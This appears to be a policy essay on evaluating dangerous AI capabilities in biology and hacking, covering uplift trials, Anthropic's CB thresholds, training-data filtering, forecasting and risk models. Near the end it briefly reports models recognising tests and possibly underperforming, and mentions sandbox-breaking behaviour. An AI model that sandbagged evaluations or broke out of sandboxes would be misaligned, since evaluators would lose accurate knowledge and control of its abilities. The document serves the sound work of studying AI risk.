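The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers, which a developer can run on every version of a model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions that experts wrote in technical language. A high score shows that the model knows the subject, but an untrained person might still be unable to use its answers.

In a simulated task, the model has to do the work itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to step 28.5. This is fairly direct evidence of hacking ability because real attacks also take place on computers, though a real company may have staff who notice the intruder and respond.

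An uplift trial compares people who can use a model with similar people who can't. Uplift is how much better the first group does. Uplift matters most in biology, where the model can only advise and a person has to do the laboratory work.

Companies often combine these methods. To evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated biology tests, two uplift trials and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

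| Test | What a good result shows | What a poor result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model has the knowledge | Better prompts or tools might bring out more |
| Simulated task | The model can do the work under test conditions | It might succeed with more attempts or further training |
| Uplift trial | These people did better with the model | More skilled users, or more time, might change the result |

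### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone got a list of goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

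The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main ones were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that biologists use to carry genes and that isn't known to cause disease. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

The AI group made somewhat more progress towards completing the tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with the internet alone, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. Combining all the data, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes everything from a reduction of about a quarter in the chance of success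 to more than a doubling.

The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The result is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all.

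The study provides even less evidence about later models. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon more than three times as long as GPT-5's. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The reasons people failed are more useful for guessing what newer models would do. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A more accurate model would make fewer of these mistakes, so this obstacle could disappear quickly. Other obstacles had more to do with manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. A smarter model might not help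 much with manual skill through the same chat window, but it might if it could watch the user's hands through a camera.

### Anthropic's two thresholds for biology

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As defined in its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

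Hong's trial is relevant to CB-1 because it tested novices on a known procedure. Assessing CB-2 requires tests with experts. Anthropic treats all its strongest recent models as having reached CB-1 but is less sure about CB-2. In June 2026 it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the argument rested mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier model across the biology tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. This is reasonable for a single step, but if every model is compared with the last one, modest differences can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

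In November Anthropic also put Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, after giving experts 16 hours to work on difficult problems with it. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. According to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

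The plans were poor, and no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were. It was good at reading literature and doing calculations but bad at telling which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have put it above. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' current failings, producing a step change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

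The figures give some support to this. The estimate of working days nearly doubled in the seven weeks between the two releases, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether 30 days would have been enough to change the decision. The model's remaining weaknesses are also mostly failures of judgement. If a new training method fixed those, its existing knowledge might suddenly become much more dangerous, with little warning from the earlier results. Anthropic could still detect the change by repeating the exercise on the finished model before release, provided it had decided beforehand what counted as a pass.

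MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, criticises Anthropic's reliance on human-intensive evaluations. The company used few experts, may not have brought out the model's full abilities, and had no third party check the result. With 16 people in a scenario, two unusually good or bad participants could noticeably change the outcome.

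*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes keeping both thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic already makes some decisions in that gap, since it adds safeguards to models that it considers below CB-2. Warning levels would help when progress is gradual. A sudden gain could skip all of them, but written criteria would still leave less room for argument afterwards.

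### Hacking ability and training data

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, shows that dangerous abilities depend on more than compute. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's pretraining text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

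The filtered version failed 19% of the tasks, and the other version failed 9.5%. A compute threshold would still treat the two versions alike, and their overall pretraining loss would probably be almost the same.

The filter did not make K3.1 Pro weak at hacking. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that its predecessor scored 33%. On a logistic scale like the Epoch index's, where going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%, removing the data reduced the model's gain over that predecessor by only about a quarter. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning, which Moonshot left in the training data.

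Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The model could not chain many exploits together on the fly as Mythos 5 could, but its dangerous abilities were still closer to Mythos 5's than to the previous Opus's. Mowshowitz suspects that its smaller size also held it back and expects that leaving out the training "won't work for long". Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5's hacking skill probably came from its general ability rather than from targeted training.

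Training data can also increase a dangerous ability. A developer could fill a small model's training with attack tasks and make it much better at hacking than its compute would suggest. Because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters, other people can train it on the material Moonshot removed. Nobody has published how much ability this would restore, but DeepSeek's R1 shows that a small amount of extra training can greatly improve a good pretrained model.

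Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in most other areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap it measured for most of 2025 was wider, at six to ten months. On general tests, Raschka put K3.1 Pro about three months behind.

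If testers find a new hacking ability in one of the leading closed models, governments and software companies have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model. They have this time only because the leading closed models gain such abilities first. They would not get it if a Chinese laboratory discovered a much better training method and published its next model.

Models less capable than the leading ones can do damage too. In another project, Epoch AI researchers gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

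### What a failed attack can't rule out

A model that breaks into a test network can break into that kind of network, but one that fails might still succeed if someone gave it better prompts or tools. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a regulator who wants to know that a model is safe needs an upper bound.

Even with perfect prompts and tools, a test with a limited number of attempts can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success each time it attempts an attack, and the attempts are independent. Testers who let it try 100 times would see no successes 37% of the time, while an attacker who let it try 500 times would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. After 100 failures in a row, the testers can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3%.

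Testers can get closer to an upper bound on a model's abilities by training it further on the dangerous task, as a determined attacker might, and testing it again. This is most important for open-weight models, which anyone can train. This method still doesn't cover tools or training methods that nobody has thought of yet.

A test can reassure people only while models fail it. Mowshowitz notes that the Claude models have nearly saturated ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 problems, but some of the others are impossible, so it is unclear how many more a model could solve. In biology, the newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Once a model passes the automated tests, its developer has to rely on experts and trials to argue that it is still safe, and these are slow. Participants in Hong and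 colleagues' trial had almost 24,000 hours of laboratory sessions in total.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently or underperform. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

Like general scores, the results of these tests come too late for a rule based on them to require good security during training. A developer can test early versions, but reinforcement learning can add abilities until training ends.

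### Whether a test measures the danger

Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. When a test measures an abstract quality, such as intelligence or the ability to help someone make a weapon, they call this construct validity. A question set can give the same score every time and still be a poor measure of danger.

The leading models of 2025 outperformed experts on questions about biology laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which people took as a sign that the models could help novices. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave novices little help in the laboratory. One explanation they give is that experts know what to ask and notice wrong answers, while novices may do neither. If so, the questions could be a reasonable measure of how much models help experts but a bad one for novices.

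The trial also has limits as a measure of danger. Participants did the steps as separate tasks and did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. Someone who completed all the tasks would have shown useful skills but would still be far from having made a weapon.

To check a question set properly, researchers would have to give models of different ability to different groups of people and see whether higher scores went with greater uplift. Testing five models, plus a group without AI, would take 2,100 participants at 350 per group. No one has done anything close to this. So far researchers have found a gap between scores and uplift for one generation of models, which isn't enough for an official to convert one into the other.

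A breakthrough could change that relationship again. Suppose a new kind of model can watch a procedure on video and correct mistakes as they happen. It might get the same exam score as an older model but help novices far more. Hacking tests have less of this problem because the test task is so close to the real one. A model that writes a working attack on Firefox has the ability being tested, whatever its design.

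### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Many dangerous tasks are too risky or expensive to test. It would help if officials could predict an AI system's success on them from its performance on safe tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) proposes a method for this that starts by describing the tasks.

They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. These include logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds. *Scales++* (2025), a later paper that reuses the rubrics, lists another as "calibrating knowns and unknowns". A language model, GPT-4o, reads each test question and rates how much of each ability the question requires, from 0 to 5. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

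A model's ability on a scale is then the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Because the levels describe the tasks, they don't change when a better model comes along. Finally, Zhou and colleagues train a small program, called an assessor, on past results to predict a model's chance of getting a question right from the question's demands. The assessor can make predictions for questions the model has never seen.

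Suppose a task needs level 4 in natural science and level 4 in knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. A model with abilities of 5 and 3 would probably fail despite knowing plenty of science. The experts described Mythos 5.2 in roughly this way. If the developer's next model had abilities of 5 and 4.5, the predicted chance of success would rise sharply, and officials would know this without anyone attempting the task.

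Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. The method's lead over other kinds of predictor was largest on tasks and benchmarks that the assessor had not seen before, which is more encouraging because a regulator would use the method on unfamiliar tasks.

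No one has yet shown that the method works for dangerous tasks. The 63 tasks consist of questions with written answers, whereas a cyberattack or a laboratory project takes hours or weeks, and each step depends on the ones before. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o could rate the demands of a task far beyond its own ability.

After a breakthrough, the ratings of old tasks would stay the same, and testers would only have to measure the new model's abilities. This makes the scales better suited to sudden change than a benchmark average. The assessor is more vulnerable to such change because it learned from language models of one general type. A new kind of model might succeed or fail for reasons outside the 18 scales, such as being able to learn permanently from its own mistakes. Testers could check for this by comparing the assessor's predictions with the new model's results on safe tasks. A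 sudden drop in accuracy would be a sign that something important had changed.

*Scales++* uses the ratings to choose a small subset of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. If that works for safety tests, developers could run them more often during training.

### Forecasting from smaller models

A developer can also forecast abilities before the main training run. It trains a series of small models with the same method, draws a curve through their results and extends it to the planned size. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it predicted GPT-4's pretraining loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

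Dangerous tasks are harder to forecast because small models usually fail them completely. If every result is zero, there is no curve to extend. One way round this is to forecast the individual steps. Take an attack with 32 steps, like the one in the CAISI and AISI tests, and suppose for simplicity that every step has the same independent chance of success and that one failure ends the attack:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
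|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that manages 80% of the steps would almost never complete the attack, so a test that counted only complete attacks would give it nearly the same score as a much weaker model. Its results on single steps would show how close it was. The table also shows how precise a forecast needs to be. If a developer expected 95% and got 99%, the forecast would be wrong by only four percentage points per step, but the model would be nearly four times as likely to complete the attack as expected.

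This calculation underestimates the chance of success in a real attack, where a model can often retry a step or find another way in. These options also complicate the forecast.

Whether forecasts hold after a breakthrough depends on the kind of breakthrough. If a new method is ten times as efficient at every size, the developer can train new small models with it and draw a new curve in a few days. If the method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, results from small models will understate it, and the forecast will be too low when officials most need it to be right. A new kind of reinforcement learning causes a similar problem, because small models may gain nothing from it until they are good enough to earn some rewards.

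Forecasts also assume that the large model will have the same mix of training data as the smaller ones. Moonshot shifted its model's hacking score by almost ten points by changing only the data, so a regulator relying on forecasts would need to know about late changes to the mix.

### From a score to an estimate of harm

A hacking score of 81% doesn't tell a government how many people will be hurt or how much money they will lose. Risk models try to answer that. In the simplest form,

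expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Analysts can split the chance of success further into stages, such as getting the materials, making the weapon and using it. Test results then help them estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts used information from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking problems, to estimate probabilities for a risk model. The experts were able to produce these estimates from test results, and the researchers considered the method promising. They could not check whether the estimates were accurate, because there are few recorded attacks to compare them with.

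Uncertainty grows quickly when a risk model multiplies several estimates. Suppose a project has three stages and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by the same factor. With Hong's central estimate of 1.42, the total risk rises 2.9-fold. With the low end of the interval, 0.74, it falls by 60%, and with the high end, 2.62, it rises 18-fold. A government would probably respond very differently to each of these results.

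A risk model is still useful for showing which unknown matters most. It can also include how many people have a dangerous AI model, which no test of the AI model itself can measure. If a discovery makes training so cheap that 100 groups can build a dangerous model instead of ten, every model may get the same test score as before while the number of attempts, and with it the expected harm, rises tenfold. Officials could update the risk model as soon as they heard of the discovery.

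The link from scores to harm is less likely to hold for a new design, because the experts' estimates come from experience with existing models. If a new design is much better at long projects than its test results suggest, the risk model's estimates will be too low until someone collects new evidence.

### Direct tests as a basis for rules

Direct tests come closer to the dangers that regulators care about than any other measure that might replace or supplement compute. They also detect any breakthrough that makes a finished model better at the tested task, whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation or a change in the data. They can therefore identify a dangerous model even from a developer with very little compute.

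Direct tests are a poor way to learn early what a model will be able to do. Forecasts can partly make up for this when training methods are stable. When they aren't, the safest course is to protect the model well during training and until the tests are done.

Different companies' models are easier to compare on hacking than on biology. CAISI and AISI could test Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the same attacks and report that Kimi K3 did better. Anthropic's biology results depend on which experts took part, how long they had and how the graders scored them, so another company's result of "15 working days" might mean something quite different. A government institute could solve most of this problem by running one trial for several companies, but that would be expensive.

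As with general scores, a company that wants lighter duties has a reason to test its model carelessly, so outside evaluators should run the tests. The company could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did. That is a safety measure that deserves credit in a closed model, but if the weights are open, testers should find out how easily someone could put the ability back.

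The costs differ so much that one rule for all dangers would make little sense. A working attack costs around $1,000, so a government could afford a basic hacking test for every general-purpose model above 10^23 FLOP, including the imaginary start-up's model with 5 × 10^24. The test might give each model 20 flaws to exploit, with a budget of $1,000 per flaw, and so cost about $20,000 per model. The flaws would have to be new, since older ones may appear in a model's training data.

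Biology needs a different arrangement because a trial with 700 people on Hong's schedule would take over 100,000 hours of laboratory time, which nobody can do for each model. A government could pay for one large trial a year with the strongest models available and use it to check what scores on the cheap question sets mean. Developers of other models would run only the question sets, and if their models scored high, they would have to add safeguards until experts had examined the models more closely. A new type of model should go straight to the experts even if its scores are ordinary, because the last trial would provide little evidence about it.
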